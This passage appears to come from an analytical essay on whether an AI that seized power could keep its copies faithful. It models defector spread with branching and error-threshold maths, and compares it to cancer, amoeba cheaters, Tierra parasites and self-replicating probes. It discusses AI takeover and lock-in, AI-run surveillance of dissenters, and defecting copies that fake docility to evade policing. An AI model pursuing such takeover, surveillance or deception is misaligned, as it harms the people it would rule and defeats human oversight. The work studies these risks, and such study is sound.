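They allow one exception to their claim that almost any values could last. If careful moral reasoning leads everyone to similar conclusions, whatever they believed at first, then an institution that kept doing philosophy would reach those conclusions too. An AI ruler that wanted to keep a strange goal might have to stop questioning whether the goal was worth having.

### Coups

Human governments often fall to their own supporters. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between coups that the army or security forces join or don't resist, and revolts that succeed despite resistance from the regime's supporters. They argue that if loyal AIs did all the essential work, such coups could not happen, because every soldier and official would share the regime's goal. With a large enough advantage in power, the regime would also be able to stop revolts by everyone else.

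MacAskill imagines that Joseph Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no one outside interfered. But Stalin's personality makes him a poor example for a harmonious government, because a copy of him might want to be the Stalin in charge, just as Salib's second AI wants credit for its own paper clips. The regime would be safer if the copies cared about the state and not about who ran it.

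Watching the rest of the population would be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, eight chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain rented for about \$10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall much further. Even a watcher for every person would use only a small part of a rich AI economy. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage where power is centralised. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect AI to help authoritarian governments identify dissenters in vast amounts of data. They also think a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time without rival states.

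These arguments are stronger against human rebels than against disloyal copies. Automation removes soldiers and officials who have families, careers and beliefs of their own. But if copies staff the army, a coup would have to come from them, so the claim that automation prevents coups already assumes that the copies stay loyal.

In discussing disease, Finnveden and colleagues accept that something like a computer virus could arise and spread inside an AI civilisation without anyone designing it. With copying errors almost eliminated, variation would come mainly from AIs having different tasks and histories. Frequent resets would reduce that variation, and supervisors could notice a bug that had started to replicate. They think a cautious institution could make such an outbreak very improbable, though supervisors would need to catch the bug before it reached them. Corrupting ideas pose the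 same problem, since a tester who studies what changed a worker's values may be changed by it too. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if even a few unaffected testers became suspicious, they could raise the alarm and have both the worker and the other testers reset.

### What the case assumes

Finnveden and colleagues share some of Hanson's doubts about whether values can be kept in a separate file. Humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI does the same, they write, it is hard to be sure that new experiences would never shift its values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions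 of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that stability is possible for a trillion years, leaving aside aliens, and consider the arguments robust enough to support a probability of at least 20%.

These judgements are about what is feasible, and are little guide to whether anybody would do it. They also depend on somebody first solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so using their case to predict how an AI ruler would behave requires a further inference. An AI that seized power against human wishes would probably be one its makers had failed to align, and it might be no better than they were at aligning other minds.

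The difficulty of giving an AI the intended goals may not matter much for plain copies, because an AI can duplicate its own weights without understanding them, and the duplicate will start out with the same dispositions. Humans who build an AI have no such shortcut. But Salib argues that an AI designing a more capable system faces the same difficulties as humans do, because the new system may have the wrong goal or pick up dangerous subgoals while it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and using many testers to check each of its decisions. A ruling AI could also stop improving once it had won. It would still have to keep its copies faithful, but it could avoid the harder problem of building faithful successors.

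*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) runs into the same difficulty when it considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help it violate other countries' sovereignty. The guarantee would have to cover any successors those systems help to build, which the paper describes as likely to be even harder than steering one system. It suggests letting an AI assist with AI development only in ways that preserve the guarantee. It also notes that developers usually want to be able to change an AI's goals in case they made a mistake, and that such a guarantee would deliberately suppress that ability. An AI ruler would face the same trade-off, since making its copies impossible to alter would stop them from drifting away from a goal but would also prevent anyone from correcting them.

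### The cost of checking

Hanson's strongest practical objection, in his reply on Overcoming Bias, was that keeping values uniform might take a lot of resources and slow innovation. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a dominant institution doesn't have to be efficient. It could stop others from using faster but less reliable AI, and then use as much time and computing power as it liked to understand its own. If it used 90% of its computing power for tests and supervision, a project that might have taken a hundred years would take a thousand.

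The ruler would not have to give up specialists either. For research and engineering, Finnveden and colleagues propose finding the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it a needed skill, and testing the result before using it. Less specialised copies would then have to approve every new insight or design. The ruler would have a set of specialists that share a tested core, and would never need to merge them into one mind. It is unclear whether small changes would be enough for the most original work, and Hanson's point about innovation remains strongest there.

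Careful checking also gives defectors an advantage, because copies that avoid it can work and multiply faster. Finnveden and colleagues think no technology would plausibly let a powerless faction overthrow a dominant coalition. That is reasonable if the ruler finds the faction while it is still small. But a ruler that had chosen a less capable kind of AI because it was more stable might have to prevent anyone, including its own engineers, from developing a more capable one.

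In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects any power that dominates the Earth to meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so a slow and heavily supervised empire might then be at a disadvantage. A threat that distant gives little reason to expect an early breakup.

Before an AI has won, it has to keep up with its rivals. Shulman expects that emulations in fierce competition would adopt changes that raised productivity even if the changes also increased the risk of insanity or altered values, because a group that fell behind might not be able to pay for its hardware. An AI's goals could therefore change a lot during the struggle for power. If it saved its state only after winning, resets would preserve whatever goals it had by then.

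Salib thinks many AIs would see the danger and refuse to improve themselves until they knew how to align the result. An AI that held back alone might lose to one that did not, but Salib replies that AIs may be better than humans at cooperating to avoid such races. If they are not, an AI must choose between moving fast with less reliable copies and moving slowly with a greater chance of defeat. The lock-in literature is mostly about what a power could do once it is dominant, and gives much less reason to expect faithful copies before then.

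### Building stability up gradually

A new ruler would not need perfect security at first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could begin by making itself stable for a few decades, use that time to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and continue from there. It would learn from its mistakes and could spread the resources needed over a long period. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government that will very probably last 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40.

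A risk of breakup that halves in every period leaves good odds even if it starts at 10%. The chance of never breaking up is then

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 0.81$$

Most of the danger comes early. The chance of surviving the first four periods is about 82%, and the chance of surviving every period is only about one percentage point lower.

If the risk in each period does not fall, the ruler will break up eventually, but longer periods can delay this for a very long time. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, with a 10% risk in each, the ruler still has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, which now add up to more than 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years.

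The risk also has to fall fast enough for permanent survival to be possible. If it is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the period, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The ruler would still have a 47% chance of lasting a thousand periods and a 24% chance of lasting a million. A constant risk that the ruler cannot remove also rules out permanent survival. If an unidentified source of drift left a risk of 0.1% in every period, the ruler would last at most a thousand periods on average, however good its other defences became.

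Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect the risk of failure to fall rapidly at first. Once an institution has set up testing and enforcement, further stability may take little extra effort, and it can learn what to repair from each failure it notices. They also allow that other factors could make each further gain harder. A ruler learns most from small failures that it survives, so it would learn nothing from a flaw that all its copies share if the flaw stays hidden until they act on it together.

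## When defectors spread in a population of copies

Finnveden and colleagues expect a ruler to lower the risk of breakup over time. If the danger comes from defectors, that risk depends on how often they appear and how well they multiply. A branching model, which tracks the descendants of each defector, treats these two factors separately.

### A branching model

Suppose an AI ruler runs $N$ copies and replaces all of them in every generation. Each new copy made from a faithful parent has a chance $u$ of being a defector, whether because of a copying error or because of something its parent learned. Each defector leaves $R$ successors on average after policing, all of them defectors too, while a faithful copy leaves one. As long as defectors are rare, their expected number $D$ follows

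$$D_{t+1} = R\,D_t + Nu$$

With a billion copies and a $u$ of one in a million, about 1,000 new defectors appear in every generation. If there are none at the start, the total after 100 generations depends on $R$:

| $R$ | Defectors after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 1.1 | about 138 million |

$R$ works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. When $R$ is below 1, the number of defectors settles at $Nu/(1-R)$ and stays there. For an $R$ of 0.9, this is 10,000, or one copy in 100,000. If $R$ were 1.1 and nothing limited their growth, defectors would go from 138 million to a majority in 14 generations. In practice, their growth would slow as they ran out of faithful copies to displace.

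If the ruler leaves $R$ at 1.1 but makes new defectors a thousand times rarer, the defectors still reach 138 million, only about 72 generations later than they otherwise would. If it lowers $R$ to 0.9 instead, they never reach that number.

Imperfect policing can keep $R$ below 1. If each defector would leave two successors without policing, $R$ is below 1 when policing stops more than half of those successors. If each would leave ten, policing has to stop more than 90%.

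These figures are averages, and a lineage can die out by bad luck even when $R$ is above 1. Suppose the number of successors varies from one defector to the next according to a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent rare events. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all the founder's successors die out, so its chance $s$ of surviving indefinitely satisfies

$$1 - s = e^{-Rs}$$

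If $R$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $s = 0$, and every lineage eventually dies out. With an $R$ of 0.9, a lineage contains ten defectors in total on average, including the founder. With an $R$ of 1.1, about 17.6% of lineages survive. At that survival rate, if one new defector appears per generation, it takes about six generations on average for one to found a lasting lineage. If one appears every thousand generations, it takes about 5,700. The waiting time therefore depends on $u$, but a lineage can last only if $R$ is above 1.

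The model leaves out strategy. A copy that can plan might do its work, leave the normal single successor and wait. Its $R$ would be exactly 1, so police looking for unusual copying would find nothing, yet 1,000 more such defectors would accumulate in every generation and could then act together. The 10,000 defectors at an $R$ of 0.9 are also more dangerous than they look, because they might be enough for a coup if they could find one another and some of them ran the weapons or the police.

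$R$ can also change. It would rise if defectors got into the police, and fall if the ruler noticed the first few hundred and improved its tests. A doomed lineage can also change again before it dies out. Suppose each of the 10,000 defectors has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of turning into a type with an $R$ of 1.1. A lineage of the new type would then take hold about once every 570 generations. If better policing kept the number of defectors at 2,000, the wait would be five times as long.

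### Cancer and Peto's paradox

The forum proponent used cancer as an example of near-identical parts that come to harm the whole, and it fits the model fairly well. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) describes how a single cell acquires the right combination of mutations, gets past the body's safeguards and uses the body's resources to multiply without limit. Lewontin's three conditions all hold, since cells differ, some divide faster than others, and daughter cells inherit the difference.

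If every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous, large animals should be riddled with cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a risk of one in a million per cell over some period. For an animal with $C$ cells, the chance of at least one cancer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^C$$

This gives 1% for 10,000 cells, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. *Cancer risk across mammals* puts the number of cells in complex organisms at millions to quadrillions, so by this calculation almost every large animal should get cancer.

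Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but they do not get cancer at anything like the rate those numbers would imply (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025, *Paradoxical indeed*). This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who noticed it in the 1970s.

Biologists disagree about how to describe the pattern. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found that larger species do get more cancer. Simons replies that the increase is tiny compared with the prediction, from about 2.5% to 7% as body mass grows roughly 3,000-fold. Compton and colleagues make the same objection. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that large birds and mammals have evolved better control of cell growth, and estimate that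 an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. On either description, the number of cells in a body is a poor guide to how often it loses control of them.

Some of the known defences lower $u$ and others lower $R$. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) reports that bowhead whales are unusually good at maintaining their DNA, so fewer of their cells go wrong. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene TP53. *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies* explains that the extra copies make potentially malignant cells more likely to destroy themselves, so fewer of those cells leave descendants. *From mice to humans* summarises a comparison of 16 mammal species, which found that long-lived species collect far fewer mutations per year, so lifetime totals are similar across species.

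Within a species, cancer is more common in larger individuals, such as big dogs and tall people. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* examines whether this happens in dogs because breeders increased their size faster than their defences against cancer could evolve. An AI that grew from a thousand copies to a billion in a year, with no change to its tests or policing, would resemble a large dog breed more than a whale, whose defences evolved along with its size.

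Natural selection gave whales their defences over millions of years, as animals with worse defences died young and left fewer offspring. A singleton has no rival singletons for selection to act on, so it would have to design its own defences and get them right with few failures to learn from. It would also need them to last much longer than a whale lives. However, it could look for weak points before they did any damage, which natural selection cannot do. Its defences would take resources from its other functions, as they do in animals. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that animals' defences use energy and compete with other vital functions.

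### Cheating in amoebae and fungi

Experiments on microbes give more direct evidence about what allows defectors to spread. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives alone in the soil while it has bacteria to eat. When food runs out, about 10,000 amoebae crawl together and build a fruiting body. Around 20% of them die to form a stalk, and the others become spores at the top, where they can be carried somewhere better. An amoeba that avoids the stalk raises its own chance of becoming a spore and lowers its neighbours' chance.

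Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues tested what happens in populations of amoebae when cheats can always find others to exploit. They started 24 lines from a single ancestor. In each round they let the amoebae grow and form fruiting bodies, collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and put a million of them on fresh plates. This mixing kept relatedness low, meaning that an amoeba's neighbours were no more likely to share its mutations than any other member of the population. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average 31% of the amoebae in a line had lost the ability to build a fruiting body of their own, and in the worst line 69% had.

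This could have been simple decay, with mutations breaking a complicated ability that the amoebae no longer needed. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* with a parallel experiment in which the amoebae never got to form groups. Mutants that could not build fruiting bodies hardly increased there, so their success in the first experiment probably came from cheating.

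Kuzdzal-Fick's colleagues also estimated how often such mutants arise. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011), an account from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how they grew 90 lines and repeatedly restarted each from one randomly chosen amoeba. After almost 1,000 generations, no line had lost the ability to build fruiting bodies. Choosing at random removes selection, so the experiment measured something like $u$. Zero losses in roughly 90,000 opportunities imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 30,000 per generation. The team calculated that the descendants of a single amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheaters threatened cooperation, so even a colony with as many cells as a blue whale would hold together.

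The single founder matters because it groups cheats with other cheats. In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) studied a mutant that won more than its share of spores in every mixture they tested but produced few or no spores on its own. They found that the mutant could not spread when relatedness was above about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that all members of a group are clones. Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies averaged 0.975, and none of the 3,316 wild spores they grew showed the defect.

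Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared high and low relatedness directly in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Ordinary colonies fuse when they meet, so nuclei from different spores share one body. A mutant strain cannot fuse, so each of its spores has to grow its own body. The experimenters kept eight lines of each kind for 31 rounds. Spore production fell threefold on average in the lines that could fuse, all of which contained cheats, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not.

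Relatedness doesn't explain everything that happens in such populations. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of the amoeba and found that cheating did not explain which strains won. But those strains had all survived in the wild, where destructive cheats are rare or absent, so we can infer little about new mutants from this result.

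An AI ruler could create high relatedness by staffing each project with fresh copies of one tested file and expanding projects based on the whole team's results. A type of copy that spoiled its team's work would then spread less. If the ruler instead pooled the copies from all its projects after every round and multiplied those with the best individual records, a copy that took credit for its colleagues' work could spread widely. But grouping doesn't protect against a defector whose team still gets excellent results.

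### Parasites in Tierra

Defectors have also evolved in software. The biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory held 60,000 instructions. He put in one 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and the simulator introduced random errors. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mostly old ones and ones that made many mistakes.

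Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) reports that parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the Tierra simulator ran. A single flipped bit could produce one by turning a marker in the middle of a program into an end marker, so that the program copied only its first 45 instructions. The short offspring had no copying code. But Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying code to reproduce. Because it was shorter, it also reproduced faster.

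The parasites did not take over, because when hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying code, made errors and were removed by the reaper. The hosts then recovered. In the model's terms, the parasites' $R$ was above 1 when they were rare and below 1 when they were common. Some 79-instruction hosts became immune, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around the immunity. Other programs evolved a way to make any parasite that borrowed their code copy them instead of itself. These hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and dominated the memory. Their descendants came to depend on one another to reproduce, and 27-instruction cheats then invaded.

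*Tierra* is still a standard example of parasitism that nobody designed, and *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) cites it as one. It is weaker evidence about a singleton, because Ray set out to make programs evolve. He deliberately added errors and designed a programming language in which an altered program would often still work. About 3% to 8% of copies of the first program contained a copying error. Nothing in Tierra inspected programs for parasitism, and a single change to the access rules, preventing programs from running their neighbours' code, would have reduced the 45-instruction parasite's $R$ to zero.

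### Working copies and the saved master

Most animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, called the germ line, early in development. Bastiaans and colleagues list this separation from the rest of the body, along with policing, among the things that limit selfish mutants. A liver tumour may kill an animal, but the animal's offspring will not inherit it.

Resets give an AI a similar barrier, with the saved master as the germ line and the working copies as the body. A defector that arises in a working copy is erased when that copy is reset. If the barrier holds completely, $R$ is zero, and the ruler in the example never has more than about 1,000 defectors at a time. To multiply, a defector would have to copy itself without authorisation or change the master.

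The ruler itself has a reason to open the barrier, because otherwise the system never learns from its work. Animals do not pass on learned skills through the germ line. But evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels.

The barrier makes it much rarer for a defector to succeed, but it also makes any success much more sudden. Suppose the ruler updates its master in each generation with lessons from 1,000 working copies. If it picks them at random and one copy in a million is a defector, the sample has a 0.1% chance of including one. If defectors are ten times as likely to be picked, because they are good at looking productive, the chance is about 1%. Tests that catch 99% of the bad lessons would reduce this to 0.01%. But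 if a bad lesson gets through, all billion copies have it in the next generation. There would be no slow spread for the police to notice, and no faithful copies left running to raise the alarm.

### The ruler as breeder

In a singleton, the ruler largely decides what gets copied, and therefore what selection among the copies favours. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a related point against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed aggressive puppies or kept them from reproducing, and this selection has made many breeds docile. Satisfying the conditions is therefore not enough to make selfish behaviour spread.

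Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A process is more Darwinian if traits pass only from parents to offspring, if changes are small and undirected, and above all if nobody with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. A well-run singleton would score low on all three, since it could give a skill to copies that do not descend from the one that learned it, redesign copies in large steps, and choose which variants to keep. Sharing skills across lineages weakens selection between them by mixing their traits. But it also gives defectors another way to spread, because a corrupted skill could convert copies descended from a faithful parent, and these converts would count towards $R$ as much as offspring do.

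The two philosophers focus mainly on humans as the breeders, but they also consider AIs that have escaped human control. They see no reason why these should fall back into slow, blind evolution, since a highly intelligent AI could plan its own development instead. But they think AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would probably evolve into dangerous, self-preserving agents. They call this "going feral", as farm animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

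A breeder can select only for traits it can observe. Boudry and Friederich mention potato plants that turned poisonous because breeders did not understand the genes they were working with, and they warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. A copy that understands the selection criteria could also fake the traits the ruler wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already need some selfishness to fake docility, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This reply has some force against Hendrycks but less against the argument from internal selection, in which the first defectors come from errors or learning and selection only has to favour the ones that hide best.

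They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. That depends on how well the ruler's tests detect copies that hide their selfishness, so the question is again whether policing keeps $R$ below 1.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AIs will not become selfish merely because some form of selection acts on them. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), a response to Boudry's separate commentary on their paper, the three researchers appeal to the precautionary principle. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to evolving dangerously, but both regard uncontrolled evolution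 as a serious threat. The three researchers propose complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction as the remedy. A new singleton would have that kind of control over its own copies. It would move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario only if its control over copying lapsed somewhere, for example at a distant outpost or in a project it trusted to make its own copies.

### Collapse, breakup or replacement

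If defectors did win, the original AI's rule could end in three ways. The first is collapse, in which the system stops working and no part of it can rule. The amoeba mutant that Gilbert and colleagues studied shows how this might happen. As the mutant became more common in a group, the group produced fewer spores, and a population made up only of these mutants might die out. An AI could collapse similarly if its defectors took computing power from the copies that kept the power stations and chip factories running. Defectors that depend on faithful copies may become less successful as those copies disappear, as Tierra's parasites did, which would make complete collapse less likely. Three of Ray's communities did die out, but because of errors rather than parasites. In two of them the programs had grown so long that hardly any could copy themselves without an error, and in the third Ray had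 raised the error rate.

The second possibility is a breakup into several independent powers. None of the experiments clearly shows this. In seven of the eight fungal lines that could fuse, cheats and cooperators were still living together after 41 rounds, but they shared a single body. A singleton in that condition would have a permanent problem with defectors but would still be a singleton. To break it up, defectors would also need to hold their own hardware, energy and weapons and defend them against the centre, and a high $R$ does not guarantee any of that.

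The third outcome is replacement. In the remaining fungal line, the cheats displaced the cooperators entirely and carried on with a lower yield. In an AI, one lineage of defectors might take over every post in the army, the police and the factories. The original AI would have lost all its power, but the world would still have a singleton, because Bostrom's definition does not require the ruler's goals to stay the same. Outsiders would have as little chance of overthrowing the new lineage as they had of overthrowing the original.

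Common descent alone would not make the new lineage a single agency, though. If each defector cared only about its own continuation, they would compete with one another as soon as the original was gone, much as Salib's two paper-clip makers compete for steel, and the result would be a breakup or a collapse. A replacement requires defectors that want the same thing for the world, or that can at least keep to a common chain of command.

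The value of $u$ also affects how many lineages succeed at the same time. In the example with a billion copies, if $u$ is one in a million and $R$ is 1.1, about 176 lasting lineages start in every generation. Hundreds of them would be growing at once, and unless their goals happened to agree, no single lineage would be likely to take over the whole system. If $u$ is one in a trillion instead, a lasting lineage starts only about once in 5,700 generations. It needs only about 200 generations to grow to a billion copies, so it will usually have finished before the next one starts. A ruler that made defection extremely rare would therefore last longer, but if internal selection did bring it down, it would more likely be replaced by a single successor than by many rivals.

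## Whether copying errors alone could produce defectors

The rarer defectors are, the longer a ruler can expect to go before one founds a lasting lineage, so their source matters. The simplest source would be random copying errors. Scientists have argued about such errors since the early 1980s, in a dispute over self-replicating space probes.

### Probes as a cancer

The physicist Frank Tipler started the dispute. He argued that a civilisation could launch one self-replicating probe, which would fly to a star, mine the asteroids there and build copies that fly on to other stars. The probes could fill the galaxy in far less time than the Earth has existed. Since nobody has found one in the solar system, Tipler concluded that no other technological civilisation exists in the galaxy.

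Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters from March 1982, contains two early replies based on copying errors. The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote that probes would mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees an exact copy and cosmic rays would keep altering them. He thought some probes' motivations might change. Three readers named Nadj expected that the probes' mechanism for recognising one another would eventually fail, and that some would then cannibalise others for raw materials. They thought infallible self-repair would take infinite energy.

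Carl Sagan and William Newman published the best-known reply in 1983. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they feared that a mutated probe might destroy its makers' home world, or escape every limit on its reproduction and, like a cancer, turn all the matter in the galaxy into probes. They concluded that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, notes that they assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. Even a small chance of losing the galaxy might deter a cautious civilisation, so their conclusion doesn't require mutation to be likely.

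According to Wiley, Tipler had already conceded the danger in his original paper. Tipler answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design probes so that a mutant never starts working. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number calculated from a file, might be enough. A new probe could calculate the checksum of its own copy of the program and start only if it matched the original's. With a 64-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 18 billion billion of passing.

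Wiley also compares the probes with cells. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley therefore puts the swarm's risk at about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk, before counting any benefit from engineering. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because each probe would contain many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. With 100,000 such parts per probe, the number of parts copied would equal the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. They still agree with Wiley that the fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

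### Machines that get worse with each generation

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald 2016) argues that copying errors would stop self-replicating probes without producing any mutants that multiply. It starts from ribosomes, the structures in a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes are themselves partly made of proteins, so a faulty ribosome can build ribosomes that are worse still. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation makes more errors than the last until the cell can no longer build proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

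A probe's machine tools would likewise have to build machine tools. In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation $n$ works at a fraction $S$ of full function and takes a time $T$ to copy itself:

$$S(n) = q^n, \qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}$$

Here $q$ is the share of function that survives each replication, $k$ sets the overall speed, and $S_d$ is the level at which replication fails. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, that replication fails once function falls to 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. Stars are 5 light years apart, and each trip between them takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They stop after 45 generations, about 225 light years from home.

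Any $q$ below 1 leads to collapse, so collapse is an assumption of the model rather than a result. Kowald accepts that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid it, but argues that nobody would want to build one. In his account, the makers have limited resources and live for a few thousand years at most, so they want results soon, and stricter quality control slows replication. An AI ruler might have no such limit on its lifespan, and once it had taken control it would have no rival to race.

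Kowald's errors also do not change the probes' goals. He stresses that the probes decay without a single bit changing in their computers. Every lineage wears out and none gains at the expense of the rest, so the process could make a singleton collapse but would not produce defectors.

Errors in the program itself are a different matter. Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that a population can preserve a program only if copying errors are rare enough. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) gives his error threshold as

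$$\mu_{\max} = \frac{\ln s}{\nu}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest tolerable chance of an error per unit, $\nu$ is the number of units in the program, and $s$ is how many times as many offspring the correct version leaves as the altered ones do. If the chance of an error per unit is $\mu$, a copy has a chance of about $e^{-\mu\nu}$ of being perfect. The correct version therefore leaves $s e^{-\mu\nu}$ perfect copies for each offspring of an altered version, and it holds its ground only if this number is above 1. For a program of a billion bits and an $s$ of 2, the limit is about seven errors per ten billion bits. Above the limit, the population dissolves into a random mixture of variants.

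The formula applies only if each generation copies the one before it and nobody corrects the errors. The threshold doesn't apply to a ruler that resets its copies from a saved original. The formula also requires the correct version to reproduce faster than the altered ones. If they reproduce equally fast ($s = 1$), the tolerable error rate is zero, and if defectors multiply faster than faithful copies, $s$ would be below 1.

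But an error rate high enough to scramble the ruler's goals over generations of copying would also scramble most defectors. Very simple defectors are an exception, because a shorter program has fewer instructions to miscopy. At an error rate of 1% per instruction, an 80-instruction program like the first one in Tierra copies itself perfectly 45% of the time, and a 45-instruction parasite does so 64% of the time. A defector that could evade an AI's police would probably need a program about as long as the ruler's own.

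### Probes that eat probes

In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes would prey on ordinary ones, which contain the materials a probe needs. This might keep the total number low enough to explain why nobody has seen a probe. Wiley replies that the predators could hardly catch their prey, because ordinary probes leave each star at top speed, heading away from home, and a mutant that arises behind them travels no faster. Only probes that stayed behind would be easy to catch.

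Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled the idea with a network of 500 stars. Ordinary probes replicate using local raw materials, up to a fixed limit, while predators replicate only by consuming ordinary probes. Both kinds move between neighbouring stars. In his basic case, each star can support 20,000 ordinary probes. For a single star, his equations settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators, after cycles of roughly nine million years. Ordinary probes also usually survive in large numbers across the network, and Forgan concluded that predation does not explain their absence from the solar system.

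Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption. A mutation that made a probe attack others would be unlikely to stop it from using ordinary raw materials as well. With $x$ originals and $y$ predators, their equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy - Bx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y + Ay + Bx$$

The original probes multiply at rate $\alpha$, are eaten by predators at a rate set by $\beta$, and mutate into predators at rate $B$. Predators multiply by eating originals at a rate set by $\delta$, grow on raw materials at rate $A$, and die at rate $\gamma$. If $A$ is larger than $\gamma$, predators increase even without prey. Once $\beta y$ exceeds $\alpha$, where $y$ is the number of predators, the originals are eaten faster than they multiply and go extinct. This happens even if $B$ is zero, so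 one mutation in the past is enough. The galaxy still fills with probes, but they are all mutants. The equivalent for a singleton would be replacement by its defecting copies.

Neither model estimates how likely random damage is to turn a probe into a working predator. Forgan includes predators from the start, and Chen and colleagues choose a value for $B$. In both models, the originals always fare worse when the two kinds meet, so neither includes anything like police that hunt down mutants. The models describe what successful defectors could do to a population that can't defend itself.

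Chen and colleagues also warn against a kill code that would disable any probe that had mutated too far. If the same system controls both self-recognition and the search for materials, one mutation might damage both and produce a predator that can eat only originals. The swarm would then stop growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues would rather let the mutants replace the originals, so that probes of some kind keep spreading. A ruler that cared about its own goals would want the opposite, because in their equations some originals survive a predator that eats only them, but none survive one that can live on raw materials.

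### Voting, codes and unreliable parts

Computers correct errors by storing more than they need. Suppose that each stored version of a bit has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, and that $p$ is one in a thousand. A majority vote among three versions fails only if at least two are wrong:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.000003$$

This is about three times in a million. A majority of five fails about once in a hundred million.

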